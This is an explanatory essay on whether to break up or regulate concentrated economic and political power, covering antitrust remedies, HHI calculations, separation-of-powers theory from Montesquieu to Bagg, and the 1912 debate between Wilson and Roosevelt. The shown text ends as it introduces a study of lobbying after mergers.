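# Breaking Up or Regulating Concentrated Economic and Political Power

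## What does it mean to break up power, and what does it mean to regulate it?

When a company, a public office or a small group of people holds great power, a society can respond in two broad ways. It can break the power up among several holders, who can then compete with or block one another. Or it can leave the power whole and regulate it, by writing rules for the holder and appointing someone to enforce them. Americans have argued over this choice since the railways and the great industrial trusts (groups of firms under common control) grew up in the late nineteenth century. The argument has since spread to the large technology companies and the few firms that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

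Economic power is the ability to set the terms on which other people buy, sell or work, usually through control of something they need. Political power is the ability to make or block decisions that bind a whole community, such as laws and taxes. People who object to a giant company may have only one of these in mind.

Some people oppose concentrated economic power because it can raise prices. Senator John Sherman's antitrust bill, as it stood in the Congressional Record for March 1890, targeted combinations of firms that hindered competition or tended "to advance the cost to the consumer". Others fear rule by the few, even if prices are low. In a 1948 Supreme Court dissent, quoted in the law-journal article *Sherman Act Applications to Predation by Controlled Economy Enterprises*, Justice William O. Douglas argued that power over the economy belongs with elected representatives and not with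 "an industrial oligarchy".

Scholars still disagree about whether antitrust policy should serve political aims as well as consumers. Chicago Booth's *If Big Tech Is a Problem, What's the Solution?* recounts a 2017 argument by the legal scholar Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that a narrow focus on consumers leaves out political aims Congress had when it passed the antitrust laws. The economist Dennis Carlton answers that a policy that includes every desirable goal gives judges no guidance on how to trade one against another, and may become "a political weapon". In practice, a strict commission that holds down a single railway's rates should satisfy someone who worries about prices, but may still leave others alarmed at how far a whole region depends on the railway's owners.

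### Measuring concentration

A monopoly is a market with one seller, and an oligopoly is a market with only a few. Either may give a firm market power, the ability to keep prices above, or quality below, what competition would allow. Some markets tend toward one seller because a single firm can serve them more cheaply than two or more could; economists call these natural monopolies. Lawyers use "monopolist" more loosely. According to the FTC, courts apply it to any firm with significant and durable market power, which they typically do not find in a firm with less than half of its market's sales. Even a large share is not enough if new firms could easily enter and win its customers.

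Suppose one company owns the only railway from a coalfield to the sea, as well as mines that produce 60 percent of the field's coal. Two independent firms produce 20 percent each and must ship over the company's line.

The common measure of concentration in a market is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* defines it as the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

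HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The result approaches zero in a market of many small firms and reaches 10,000 in a market with one. For the coalfield as it stands:

60² + 20² + 20² = 3,600 + 400 + 400 = 4,400

If a court or agency turned the company's mines into two equal and independent firms, the index would fall to:

30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

The effect of a breakup on the index depends largely on how the firm is divided. Splitting a firm into parts with shares of *a* and *b* percent lowers the index by 2*ab*, the difference between (*a* + *b*)² and *a*² + *b*². Dividing the coal firm's 60 percent share into two equal halves would lower the index by 1,800 points, while selling one small mine with 5 percent of the coal would lower it by only 550 (2 × 55 × 5). US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, so this coalfield would still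 be highly concentrated even after the equal split.

If the company instead bought one of the independents, the index would rise by 2,400 points (2 × 60 × 20). Under their 2023 guidelines, the U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC presume that a merger will substantially lessen competition if it adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. The guidelines are still in use, including for AI deals. Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reports that an FTC lawyer said they help the agency judge mergers in such a volatile field.

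The index is limited because it covers only one market at a time. If the company sold all its mines to a single buyer, the coal index would stay at 4,400 and the rail index at 10,000, yet the independents would no longer have to ship their coal with a competitor. In *Town of Concord, Massachusetts v. Boston Edison Company*, a federal appeals court opinion, Breyer (1990) uses an example from aluminium to show why that matters. A producer sells raw metal to independent workshops at $100 a ton. They spend $50 a ton turning it into sheet, while the producer sells its own sheet at $145. At that price, the workshops lose $5 on every ton and eventually go out of business. Lawyers call this a price squeeze, and a railway that owns mines could do the same through its freight rates.

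### The range of responses

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly*, a 2008 report that the department withdrew the following year, places court remedies on a spectrum. Structural remedies change who owns or controls assets. Conduct remedies leave a firm intact but require or forbid certain actions. Legislatures and agencies have further options, and the table below lists responses from most to least structural.

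| Response | What it means | What it would do to the railway company |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolution | The firm ceases to exist and successors take over its assets | The company ends; one new firm gets the line and two others get the mines |
| Divestiture | The firm must sell or spin off a part of itself | The company keeps the line and half its mines, and sells the other half to a new competitor |
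| Structural separation | A rule bars one firm from operating at two stages of a supply chain | The company must choose between rails and coal, and cannot buy its way back later |
| Merger control | Officials review acquisitions and can oppose them or seek conditions | The company keeps what it has but cannot buy the independent mines |
| Conduct remedy | An order requires or forbids particular behavior | The company must give the independents wagons on the same terms as its own mines |
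| Public-utility regulation | A standing authority supervises prices, service and equal treatment | A commission approves freight rates and hears complaints from shippers |
| Public ownership | A government or a town owns the firm | The state buys the line, and officials who answer to voters run it |

The order is rough. Public ownership comes last because the firm stays in one piece, although its ownership changes completely. Merger control does nothing about the 60 percent of the coal that the company already has. It can also overlap with the responses next to it in the order. National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* describes a merger of two asphalt companies in which New York and Pennsylvania agreed to a settlement that included divesting four facilities. According to Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026), both federal agencies have also signaled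 renewed openness to conduct remedies in merger cases as an alternative to blocking a deal.

A structural remedy also needs a workable place to divide the company. Recently merged companies usually still have clear lines between their units, as the U.S. Department of Justice pointed out in its 2008 report, whereas a firm that grew from within may not. The imaginary company has an obvious dividing line between its rails and its mines, but none within the railway line itself. If the line were split at the halfway point, each half would be a monopoly, because every ton of coal would still have to cross both.

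### Proven wrongdoing and rules set in advance

Antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law, mainly works after the fact, when someone accuses a firm of breaking a general rule and a court decides the case. The central American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1, which covers agreements, outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". The FTC notes that the Supreme Court long ago read this to mean only unreasonable restraints, since even an ordinary business partnership restrains trade in some sense. A few practices, such as plain agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide markets, are almost always illegal, and courts accept no justification for them.

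Section 2 can apply to a firm acting alone. The U.S. Code's *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty* (2011) makes it a crime to monopolize any part of interstate or foreign trade, or to attempt or conspire to do so, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation. But size alone is not illegal. American law has no "no fault" monopolization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monopoly and Monopolization*, and a court must find bad conduct as well as monopoly power. A firm may lawfully win a monopoly through a better product, better management or historical accident. It may even charge high prices, according to the government's *Fact Sheets for Single Firm Conduct*.

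So the railway company does not violate Section 2 merely by building the only line and charging high prices for it. It might violate Section 2 if it withheld wagons from the independent mines to take over the coal trade and could not show a legitimate business reason. Even then, a court would not automatically break it up. After courts found that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in computer operating systems, the case ended, according to the FTC, with a settlement in which the company agreed to stop certain conduct.

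Regulation in the narrower sense sets rules in advance that bind a firm whether or not it has done anything wrong. Breyer writes that antitrust and economic regulation both aim at low prices, innovation and efficient production, but regulators pursue these goals directly by controlling prices, while antitrust protects a competitive process that tends to achieve them. In the case he was deciding, the towns of Concord and Wellesley had persuaded a jury that their electricity supplier, Boston Edison, had subjected them to a price squeeze. The appeals court reversed the verdict, largely because public agencies already regulated the company's wholesale and retail prices.

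Carlton and Picker (2014) write in *Antitrust and Regulation* that antitrust "can say no, but struggles with saying yes". A federal judge is a generalist who can readily forbid a price-fixing deal but is poorly equipped to work out a fair freight rate. A specialized agency can set the rate, but it is more exposed to regulatory capture, in which the regulator favors the interests of the industry it oversees. They also explain why Congress gave the railways a commission in 1887 but left the rest of the economy to the courts in 1890. Inconsistent decisions do more damage to railways because they form a network. If one authority requires rails 5 feet apart and another 4 feet 6 inches, trains cannot run through, whereas two courts could disagree about a local trade without much harm.

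Some policies don't fit the division between acting after the fact and acting beforehand. Merger control is part of antitrust law, but it applies before a merger takes place. The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially, and since 1976 companies planning large mergers have had to notify the government first. Structural separation can come from either antitrust or regulation. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, Khan (2019) examined five American separation regimes in railways, banking, television and telecommunications. Congress imposed two by statute, agencies imposed two by regulation, and one came from an antitrust case.

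### Dividing an office or supervising it

Constitutions involve the same choice. One way to limit a powerful office is to divide its powers among several holders. An American bill normally becomes law only if the House, the Senate and the president all agree, and Carlton and Picker treat each as able to block a change that the other two want. (Congress can override a veto, but only with two-thirds of each chamber.) A legislature can also give power to a small commission instead of a single official. This may divide power less than it appears to, since the president usually chooses the chair and the president's party usually controls the commission.

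The alternative is to keep one person in charge but subject that person to checks. Courts can strike down an unlawful order, auditors can examine the accounts, and voters can remove the holder at the next election. In April 1952, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize and run most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him because the order exercised lawmaking power, which the Constitution gives to Congress alone. The ruling blocked one order without dividing the presidency, much as a conduct remedy makes a firm give up a practice without taking its assets. But this check depended on an earlier division of power, since a court that answered to the president could hardly have ruled against him.

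Voters can also supervise a business through elections. No agency regulated the retail electricity prices of the towns of Concord and Wellesley, which owned their local distribution systems. Breyer explains that the customers had indirect control "through the ballot".

### How the two courses mix

The jurist Zechariah Chafee, who sat on a commission on the American press in the 1940s, wondered whether the giants of the day "should be slain or persuaded to be good". MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, quotes the line and favors persuasion for today's online companies. In his view, a breakup would still require continuing supervision, because the separated firms could use contracts to rebuild much of what they had lost in ways that shut out competitors.

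Supporters of breakups mostly accept the point, even if they reject his conclusion. The law professor Zephyr Teachout and the antimonopoly campaigner Matt Stoller, both cited by Chicago Booth, want breakups and regulation together. The two are also closely linked historically. In *American Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law*, Novak traces the modern law of regulated industries to the combination of public-utility ideas with a growing popular campaign against monopoly.

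American railways did own coal mines, and their case shows how much supervision it can take to keep two businesses separate. By 1900, Khan writes, six firms held 90 percent of the country's anthracite, a hard coal, and independent mines complained that the railways would not give them enough wagons. Congress responded in 1906 with the "commodities clause", which barred railways from carrying across state lines any goods that they had mined or made, or in which they had any interest. It exempted timber after several senators objected that lumber railways would go bankrupt.

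The rule was simple to state, but the railways spent more than a decade testing it in court. The Supreme Court first held that a railway could carry coal it had mined if it gave up ownership before the journey began, and could also carry the coal of a genuinely separate company in which it held shares. In 1911 the Court ruled that a railway broke the law if it used its shares to run a coal company like one of its own departments. Four years later it considered a coal company that was separate from a railway on paper but shared directors and an office building with it, and whose president was also the railway's vice president. The Court found that the two were not dealing at arm's length. In 1920 it ordered the complete separation of a railway and a coal business owned by the same holding company. By then the judges were examining who actually controlled whom, case by case, which is close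 to the work of a regulator. Railways still dominated the coal trade, and observers partly blamed J.P. Morgan and other large banks, whose schemes brought multiple interests under common control.

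## Why have political thinkers wanted power divided, and why have others wanted it supervised?

Eighteenth-century writers argued for dividing the power of governments, and American reformers later applied much of their argument to large companies. Opponents have usually replied that a single holder of power is easier to watch and gets more done.

### Montesquieu's three powers

The French judge and nobleman Montesquieu set out the classic argument for dividing power in his *Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He defined political liberty as the peace of mind people have when they believe they are safe, and he thought government should leave nobody with reason to fear anyone else. He wrote that experience shows people with power tend to abuse it until they meet a limit. He argued that even virtue needs limits, so government must be structured so that one power checks another.

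Montesquieu separated three kinds of government work: making laws, carrying out public decisions, and judging crimes and disputes. A ruler who both makes and executes the laws can pass tyrannical laws and then enforce them tyrannically. Judges who also legislate have arbitrary control over people's lives, since they can change the rules meant to bind them. Judges who also run the executive can oppress people by force.

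Giving each task to a different holder would not be enough unless each could resist the others. In Montesquieu's model, which he took from England, nobles and commoners sit in separate houses, and each house can reject the other's bills. The monarch can veto bills from both and holds executive power alone, because it has to be used quickly. The legislature can investigate whether officials have carried out its laws, so the model includes some supervision as well as division. Montesquieu admitted that powers balanced this way should come to a standstill. His only answer was that human affairs have to move, so the three would have to move together. The US government has repeatedly shut down over unpassed budgets, which suggests that divided powers don't always move together.

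Montesquieu worried about Venice because the republic gave making laws, carrying them out and judging cases to three separate bodies but filled all of them from the same class of nobles, which in his view made them almost one power. In Poland, by contrast, power was thoroughly divided. Its laws aimed at the independence of individuals, he wrote, and the result was "the oppression of the whole". A single deputy could block the Polish parliament, while the nobles ruled over serfs on their own estates and the king was too weak to protect them.

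### Madison on factions and offices

James Madison wanted to protect minorities from elected majorities as well as from kings. In 1787 he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay were writing newspaper essays to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Madison's *The Federalist 10* defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest that works against other people's rights or the community's lasting interests.

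Madison argued that a government could remove the causes of faction only by abolishing liberty or by giving everyone the same opinions and interests. He thought abolishing liberty would be worse than faction itself, and uniformity was impracticable because people reason differently and own different amounts of property. He also did not trust legislators to settle disputes between factions fairly. When a bill about private debts comes up, creditors and debtors vote on their own case, and the larger side will probably win. He concluded that a government could only control the effects of faction.

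A majority can vote down a minority faction, but a majority faction is more dangerous because it has the votes. Madison's main remedy was a large country, which contains more interests than a small one, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing anyone. If it does share one, its members will find it harder to discover their own strength and act together. Madison was disagreeing with Montesquieu, who had argued that republics naturally need a small territory because in a large one the public good gives way to a thousand private interests.

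But the same obstacles also face a majority with a just complaint. Madison's examples of "improper or wicked" projects were paper money, the abolition of debts and an equal division of property, all of which would have hurt creditors or the rich. He also worried little about minority factions, although he admitted that they might clog the administration. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain. A dozen companies may therefore prevail over millions of customers without winning a vote.

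In *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788, Madison argued that each branch of government should be independent, with its members having as little say as possible in appointing or paying the members of another. (Hamilton also claimed the essay, but its contents point to Madison.) Officials also need the legal means to resist encroachment by other branches and a personal motive to use them. A senator who defends the Senate's powers also defends his own importance. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison wrote. Because legislatures tend to dominate republics, he wanted to split Congress into two houses and strengthen the executive. Federalism would provide a "double security" because the state and national governments would restrain each other and each would also be divided internally.

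A recent dispute shows why Madison cared about appointments. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees who say the government fired them unlawfully. According to Executive Functions' *Trump's Impact on Executive Power, Eleven Months In*, President Donald Trump removed one of its members in February 2025, and another member's term ended the same month. By removing a member, the president helped leave the board with too few members to rule on his administration's firings until the Senate confirmed a new one in October.

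Federalism can protect states that oppress their own citizens. Madison expected small communities to oppress minorities more easily than large ones, and predicted that this would happen in Rhode Island if it were left to itself. Southern states practiced such oppression on a much larger scale after the Civil War, keeping most Black citizens from voting for generations. The division of power between Washington and the states helped to shield them. Much of the practice ended only with a national law, the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

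### Hamilton's case for a single executive

In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Hamilton argued that the executive should be one person, because one person can act with more decision, secrecy and speed than several, who will quarrel. He warned that a divided command could be disastrous in a war. He accepted, though, that a legislature should have many members, because disagreement there encourages deliberation and slows down bad laws.

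He put at least as much weight on responsibility. When several people share an office, he wrote, the arrangement "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility", because each can blame the others and the public can't tell who is lying. In New York, for example, the governor already shared the power of appointment with a council, and some of the appointments were scandalous. The governor blamed the council, its members blamed his nominations, and voters couldn't know whom to punish.

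Hamilton also denied that power is safer with a handful of people than with one. He argued that dividing power protects people only if the holders are too numerous to combine easily. A council of six to twelve could unite behind a cunning leader, and would then have more influence than any single member while attracting less suspicion than one person acting alone. His example was the ten decemvirs of ancient Rome, who usurped power together and were more frightening than any one of them would have been. Economists worry similarly about markets with three or four sellers, who can fix prices more easily than thirty could.

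But he also counted secrecy among the advantages of a single executive, and secrecy makes it easier for that person to hide mistakes. Knowing whom to blame is useful only if someone else can find out what happened and has the power to act on it. In practice that means a legislature, a court or an electorate, and an executive who dominates the legislature and the courts will have less to fear from voters.

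### Do parties and public opinion matter more than offices?

Madison assumed that officials would defend their own branch. In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that officials mostly defend their party. When one party holds both the presidency and Congress, its members in Congress usually want the president to succeed. One party has controlled both more often than not since 1832, according to The Law School Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*. Montesquieu saw a similar problem in Venice, where a single class held the separate powers.

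The best-known congressional investigations of presidents fit this account. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* points out that Watergate, the 1975 inquiry into domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and the Iran-Contra hearings all took place when Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president. Levinson and Pildes suggested giving the minority party its own oversight tools, such as subpoena power, to make up for the weaker checks under one-party rule.

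They also went too far in claiming that courts can check a national majority only when the parties share control. Democrats held the White House and both houses of Congress in 1952, and Democratic presidents had appointed all nine justices, yet the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing the steel mills. Parties are also less united than the theory requires. Elinson (2023) objects in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* that scholars who stress fights between parties have underestimated the constitutional importance of fights within them.

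Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, made a broader attack on Madison in *The Executive Unbound* (2010). Posner's summary for The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, describes a system of executive primacy in which Congress and the courts play only a marginal role. As Huq (2012) explains in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, they argue that legislators and judges lack the information and speed to keep up with a modern executive. In a crisis, Congress delegates broad new powers, and judges hesitate to second-guess officials who know more than they do. Posner and Vermeule noted, for example, that court orders accounted for less than 4 percent of releases from the Guantánamo Bay prison. They also argue that the statutes meant to control agencies contain so many exceptions and vague standards that a president can usually get around them.

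They argued that presidents are still constrained, because voters can't easily tell whether a president who asks for more power means well, so presidents have to earn their trust. One way is to do things that a badly motivated president would be unwilling to do, such as disclosing information, appointing opponents or handing a decision to an independent commission. A president may accept some limits to get more freedom elsewhere. Presidents who want to be reelected need this trust most, but those in a second term still care about their legacy. Harvard Law School's *New book by Vermeule and Posner* lists media exposure, public opinion and party competition as the checks the two authors would rely on.

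Huq's reply begins with the financial crisis of September 2008. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of their legal authority, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson knelt to ask House Speaker Nancy Pelosi for help. On Posner and Vermeule's theory, he should hardly have needed to ask, because this was a technical emergency and the executive knew far more about it than Congress. Congress also used spending laws to stop President Barack Obama from emptying Guantánamo. Huq concludes that law and politics work together and can't replace each other.

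The second Trump administration is a harder test, because Republicans controlled both the White House and Congress in 2025 and 2026. The early evidence favored the skeptics. Grossmann (2025), in *The Supreme Court is enabling Trump's executive power*, described a Court that often sided with the president after lower courts had ruled against him. By mid-2026, however, Executive Functions' *The Powerful, Resilient, Independent Supreme Court* cited decisions on tariffs, birthright citizenship and the independence of the Federal Reserve as significant legal constraints that the Court had enforced. Legal checks survived one-party government, though they worked slowly and left the president considerable room to act.

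Public opinion also depends on law more than Posner and Vermeule acknowledge. Elections happen on time because the law sets the date, and voters learn about misconduct partly because courts and committees can force officials to produce documents. The Claremont Review of Books' *A review of The Executive Unbound* finds that the book alternates between a bold claim that the Madisonian system is obsolete and a softer claim that politics restrains the executive better than law does. The softer claim is easier to defend, but it still depends on some of the divisions of power that Posner and Vermeule dismiss in the bolder one.

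### The election of 1912

Madison thought that rival interests could make up for weak motives "through the whole system of human affairs, private as well as public". The analogy with business is imperfect because the Senate can block a bill from the House, but a rival company can't veto a monopolist's decision. It can only give customers and workers somewhere else to go. American opponents of monopoly cared a great deal about having that alternative. White (2023), in *From Antimonopoly to Antitrust*, writes that they considered anyone a monopolist who could deny others reasonable access to something they needed for their life or business, whatever happened to prices.

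By the end of the nineteenth century these opponents had split. Some still wanted to break monopolies up, while others thought monopoly was inevitable and wanted public control of it. Economists instead judged each trust by its effects on prices, wages and output. When all three groups met at a conference in Chicago in 1899, the politician William Jennings Bryan told a cheering audience that there were no good monopolies and that the federal government should have the power to destroy every trust. But he didn't name an agency to do it. His allies had learned to distrust commissions, which companies could capture, and courts, which had repeatedly let them down.

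In the presidential election of 1912, voters could choose between programs that reflected this disagreement. Theodore Roosevelt, a former president running for the new Progressive Party, believed that large combinations resulted from economic forces that legislation could not stop. In a speech in Kansas in 1910, he had said that the answer lay "not in attempting to prevent such combinations, but in completely controlling them". His party's platform proposed a strong federal commission to supervise large industrial corporations permanently, much as the Interstate Commerce Commission already supervised railways. President William Howard Taft, the Republican candidate, relied on the Sherman Act and the courts. The Supreme Court had upheld the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, and Taft's administration brought more antitrust suits in four years than Roosevelt's had in more than seven. The Socialist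 candidate, Eugene Debs, wanted public ownership.

"I am for big business, and I am against the trusts," Woodrow Wilson, the Democrat, wrote in *Monopoly, or Opportunity?*, a chapter of his 1913 book *The New Freedom*. In his view, a big business had won its customers through efficiency, whereas promoters had assembled a trust by buying competitors at several times their value. The trust then had to charge high prices to pay for them, so it couldn't afford competition. If a newcomer appeared in one town, the trust could sell at a loss there, cover the loss with profits from elsewhere, and do the same in the next town. Wilson wanted to outlaw these tactics and let efficient firms of any size win.

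His adviser Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, put the choice as one between "regulating monopoly" and "regulating competition". In *The Solution of the Trust Problem*, a 1913 article for Harper's Weekly, Brandeis claimed that no firm had ever suppressed competition simply by being more efficient. Firms did it through agreements or methods designed to crush a rival, such as secret railway rebates, fake independent companies and control of raw materials. Congress could therefore list the methods and ban them. If an industry did turn out to need a monopoly, he thought the public should own it.

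Brandeis overstated his history, because natural monopolies do exist, as he partly conceded by making an exception for public monopoly. But Taft's approach had weaknesses too. White describes the objections of John Bates Clark, the leading American economist of the time. Clark thought that court decisions left businesses unsure what was legal and usually came after a trust had already destroyed its competitors. In 1901 he had expected the possibility of new rivals to be enough to restrain the trusts. By 1912 he had concluded that a trust's reputation for unfair tactics was often enough to scare new rivals away.

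### Would the trusts have captured Roosevelt's commission?

Wilson's main argument against Roosevelt was political. In *Benevolence, or Justice?*, another chapter of *The New Freedom*, he reasoned that a government that tells businesses how to operate gives them a powerful motive to control it. He thought they were also well placed to do so, because they had most of the energy and talent. He compared the government to a senior partner who nominally runs a firm while the junior partner does the work. He concluded that big businessmen "must capture the government, in order not to be restrained too much by it", and asked who would be master of the government once it had become master of the corporations.

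The point about incentives has held up, and the economist George Stigler built a general theory of regulatory capture on similar reasoning in 1971. But Wilson also said that the trusts had already captured the government. If so, they had done it without Roosevelt's commission, and a government they controlled would be unlikely to enforce Wilson's own rules either. His other evidence was that leading figures in the steel trust had supported supervision. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Taft's administration had sued to dissolve United States Steel in 1911, and a company facing a breakup might prefer even a strict commission.

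The argument is strongest against agencies that can grant valuable favors. A commission that approves a monopoly's prices can protect the monopoly's profits for years, and Wilson warned that whatever the trusts did would then have "the license of the federal government". Firms have less to gain from capturing an agency that enforces a general ban on unfair tactics, although a firm can still gain a lot by persuading officials to drop a case.

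Wilson won with about 42 percent of the vote because Roosevelt and Taft split the Republicans. He wrote that most of the nation had rejected Roosevelt's platform, but most voters had rejected his own too. The laws that Congress passed in 1914 drew on all three candidates' programs. The Clayton Act followed Brandeis and Wilson in naming forbidden practices, including some kinds of price discrimination, exclusive dealing and mergers when they threatened competition. The Federal Trade Commission Act created a permanent expert body, as Roosevelt had wanted, but limited it to stopping "unfair methods of competition" and gave it no general power to set prices. The Sherman Act stayed in force and courts still made the final decisions, as Taft would have wished.

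Brandeis had called the two policies irreconcilable, but he had also asked for a federal board or commission to supplement the courts. Both he and Clark supported the result. White notes that the Clayton Act was supposed to free labor unions from antitrust suits, but that judges largely undid this by returning to older common-law reasoning.

### Simons and Friedman on natural monopoly

The 1914 laws did little to settle what should happen when competition can't work. Although he defended free markets, the University of Chicago economist Henry Simons argued in *A Positive Program for Laissez Faire* (1934) that the state should own and run such businesses, including railways and utilities. He thought regulation would leave the monopoly in private hands and give it the protection of the law. He called monopoly the great enemy of democracy, whether held by companies or powerful unions. Elsewhere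 in the economy, he wanted the government to break up giant corporations and limit the size of new ones, because he doubted that many of them needed to be so large to produce efficiently.

Simons's student Milton Friedman agreed with him about the problem but not the remedy. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he wrote that a natural monopoly leaves a choice between private monopoly, public monopoly and public regulation, all of them bad. Simons had seen American regulation and preferred public ownership, while the German economist Walter Eucken had seen Germany's state railways and preferred regulation. Friedman reluctantly concluded that unregulated private monopoly might be the least bad if people could tolerate it, because technology would often undermine it. Regulators tend to outlast the problem they were set up to solve. Friedman argued that by the time trucks could compete with trains,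 the railway commission was protecting the railways from trucks.

Friedman also had a political reason. A market separates economic power from political power, so wealthy people can finance opposition to the government. Simons feared concentrated power, yet his plan would make officials the employers of every railway worker. But Friedman's willingness to wait for competition could do great harm. Congress created the railway commission in 1887, and trucks did not become serious competitors over long distances for several decades. A farmer who depended on one line might have waited a lifetime for relief. Friedman conceded that regulation or public ownership could be better when a monopoly is strong and sells something essential, but that describes many of the monopolies people most want to control.

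### Countervailing power

John Kenneth Galbraith, another economist, thought both sides were wrong about where restraint comes from. In *American Capitalism* (1952), he argued that powerful buyers, rather than other sellers, often restrain a powerful seller. Large retail chains could force down manufacturers' prices, and unions could force up the wages that steel companies paid. He called this countervailing power. It arises partly by itself, because a strong firm's profits give its suppliers and customers a reason to organize. Where they are too weak to do so, the government can help, as Congress did in 1935 when it protected the right to form unions. This approach strengthens the people who deal with a large firm and leaves the firm intact.

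Stigler asked in a 1954 article why two giants that bargain with each other should pass any of the gains on to the public when they could share the monopoly profits between themselves. Galbraith admitted that countervailing power fails when demand is too high, because a company can then give its union a raise and increase prices to cover it.

White describes an earlier experiment in coal that had similar strengths and weaknesses. From 1886, miners and mine owners across a region stretching from western Pennsylvania to Minneapolis met in a Joint Convention with equal numbers of votes. They set wages and working conditions district by district, and the threat of strikes backed up the agreements. The miners got more control over their work, and consumers paid more for coal. But the convention had no power over the railways, which tempted owners to leave by changing freight rates to favor outside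 coal. It collapsed with the coal market in the depression of 1893.

### Freedom as non-domination

Wilson had another objection to Roosevelt's plan, which would apply even if the commission were honest and the trusts behaved well. However benevolent the master might be, he said, "I will not live under a master." The philosopher Philip Pettit developed this old republican idea into a theory of freedom in *Republicanism* (1997). He defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to someone else's unchecked power, even if that power goes unused. By this definition, an enslaved person with a kindly master who never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere tomorrow and the enslaved person has to stay on good terms with him. If freedom meant only being left alone, that person would count as free.

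A coal mine that depends on one railway is in a similar position. Its owner may get fair rates every year and still avoid criticizing the railway in public. Pettit argues that people can escape this kind of dependence by becoming equal enough in power to defend themselves, or that a public authority can protect them, so long as the people it governs control it in turn. He relies mainly on the public authority, because a contest among private powers can leave everyone insecure. His theory therefore doesn't automatically favor breakups. Splitting the railway at its halfway point, for example, would make the mine owner dependent on two companies instead of one.

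Thomas Simpson, another philosopher, argued in 2017 that non-domination is impossible because a large enough group of citizens could always combine against any one person, and no constitution could stop them if they all wanted to. Frank Lovett and Pettit replied the following year that scattered people who could combine do not yet dominate anyone, because they can't act as one. That seems right, but it also means that the companies created by a breakup are safer than the original only while they can't coordinate. Hamilton made the same point about small councils.

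### Bagg and the dispersion of power

Samuel Bagg, a political theorist, brings many of these ideas together in *The Dispersion of Power* (2024). He doubts that elections can carry out the will of the people, or that more deliberation and participation would fix them, because wealthy and well-organized groups tend to dominate those settings too. He thinks a more realistic aim for democracy is to keep any group from capturing public power for its own benefit. Elections remain indispensable because they prevent the worst kinds of tyranny, but they leave large inequalities in place. Bagg would address these directly with policies that reduce the advantages of the rich, and would help ordinary people organize to oppose those in power. In related work, he has proposed having panels of randomly chosen citizens oversee officials, since random selection makes it harder to buy influence over the panels.

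This differs from making government smaller, because Bagg wants to keep public power and protect it from capture. But his goals are in tension, because taxing great fortunes and breaking up companies takes a strong government, and the stronger it is, the more valuable it becomes to whoever captures it. If reformers respond by adding local boards, vetoes and rights to sue, companies can use these too, often with better lawyers.

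In *Private Power and American Democracy* (1966), the political scientist Grant McConnell examined the local boards of ranchers that the federal government consulted after 1934 about who could graze livestock on public land in the West. The boards were meant to bring decisions closer to the people affected. McConnell found that a few of the more powerful ranchers tended to control them, and that small local constituencies of this kind often strengthened private elites. Other people with an interest in the land, including the American public, which legally owned it, had little say.

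## Does economic concentration turn into political power?

Brandeis and Wilson feared that large firms would use their money to control the government. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales turned that fear into a theory that researchers can partly test. He describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that came to rule Florence. A firm with market power earns profits above the competitive level and spends some of them on political influence. Officials respond with favorable rules, such as a barrier to new competitors. These rules protect or increase the firm's profits, which it can use to buy more influence.

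Strong competition should prevent a cycle in which economic and political power reinforce each other, because it leaves firms with little money to spend on political influence. Market power also gives a firm a stronger motive to seek that influence, since a monopolist has more to lose from a hostile government.

The English East India Company used wealth from its monopoly to buy the political influence that protected it for more than two centuries. In 1600 it received a trading monopoly for 15 years. When Parliament later chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the competitor's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million in return for a renewed monopoly. Through more lobbying and bribes, it kept its monopoly on most of its trade until 1813 and on tea until 1833.

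Modern companies seem to spend surprisingly little on lobbying. Google spent $16 million in 2014, about 0.02 percent of its revenue. Zingales suggests that a small effort may be enough because the public is poorly organized. Companies can also influence officials without paying them, for example through the prospect of a job after they leave office. That prospect is more believable if the company looks certain to survive, so market power can bring influence even when the company spends nothing.

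He would therefore judge corporate power by what companies get. In 1998, for example, Congress extended existing copyrights by 20 years, a few years before Disney's earliest Mickey Mouse copyright would have expired. This favor had no obvious public benefit, since it covered even the works of dead authors, whom it could not encourage to write more. But results alone can mislead, because a company may get what it wants for reasons unrelated to its influence.

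### Do firms lobby more after they merge?

Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, tested whether firms seek more political influence after they merge. They reasoned that when two competing firms gain from a political favor, part of the benefit goes to their customers, because each firm cuts its price to take sales from the other. If the firms merge, they keep more of the benefit and should be willing to spend more to get the favor.

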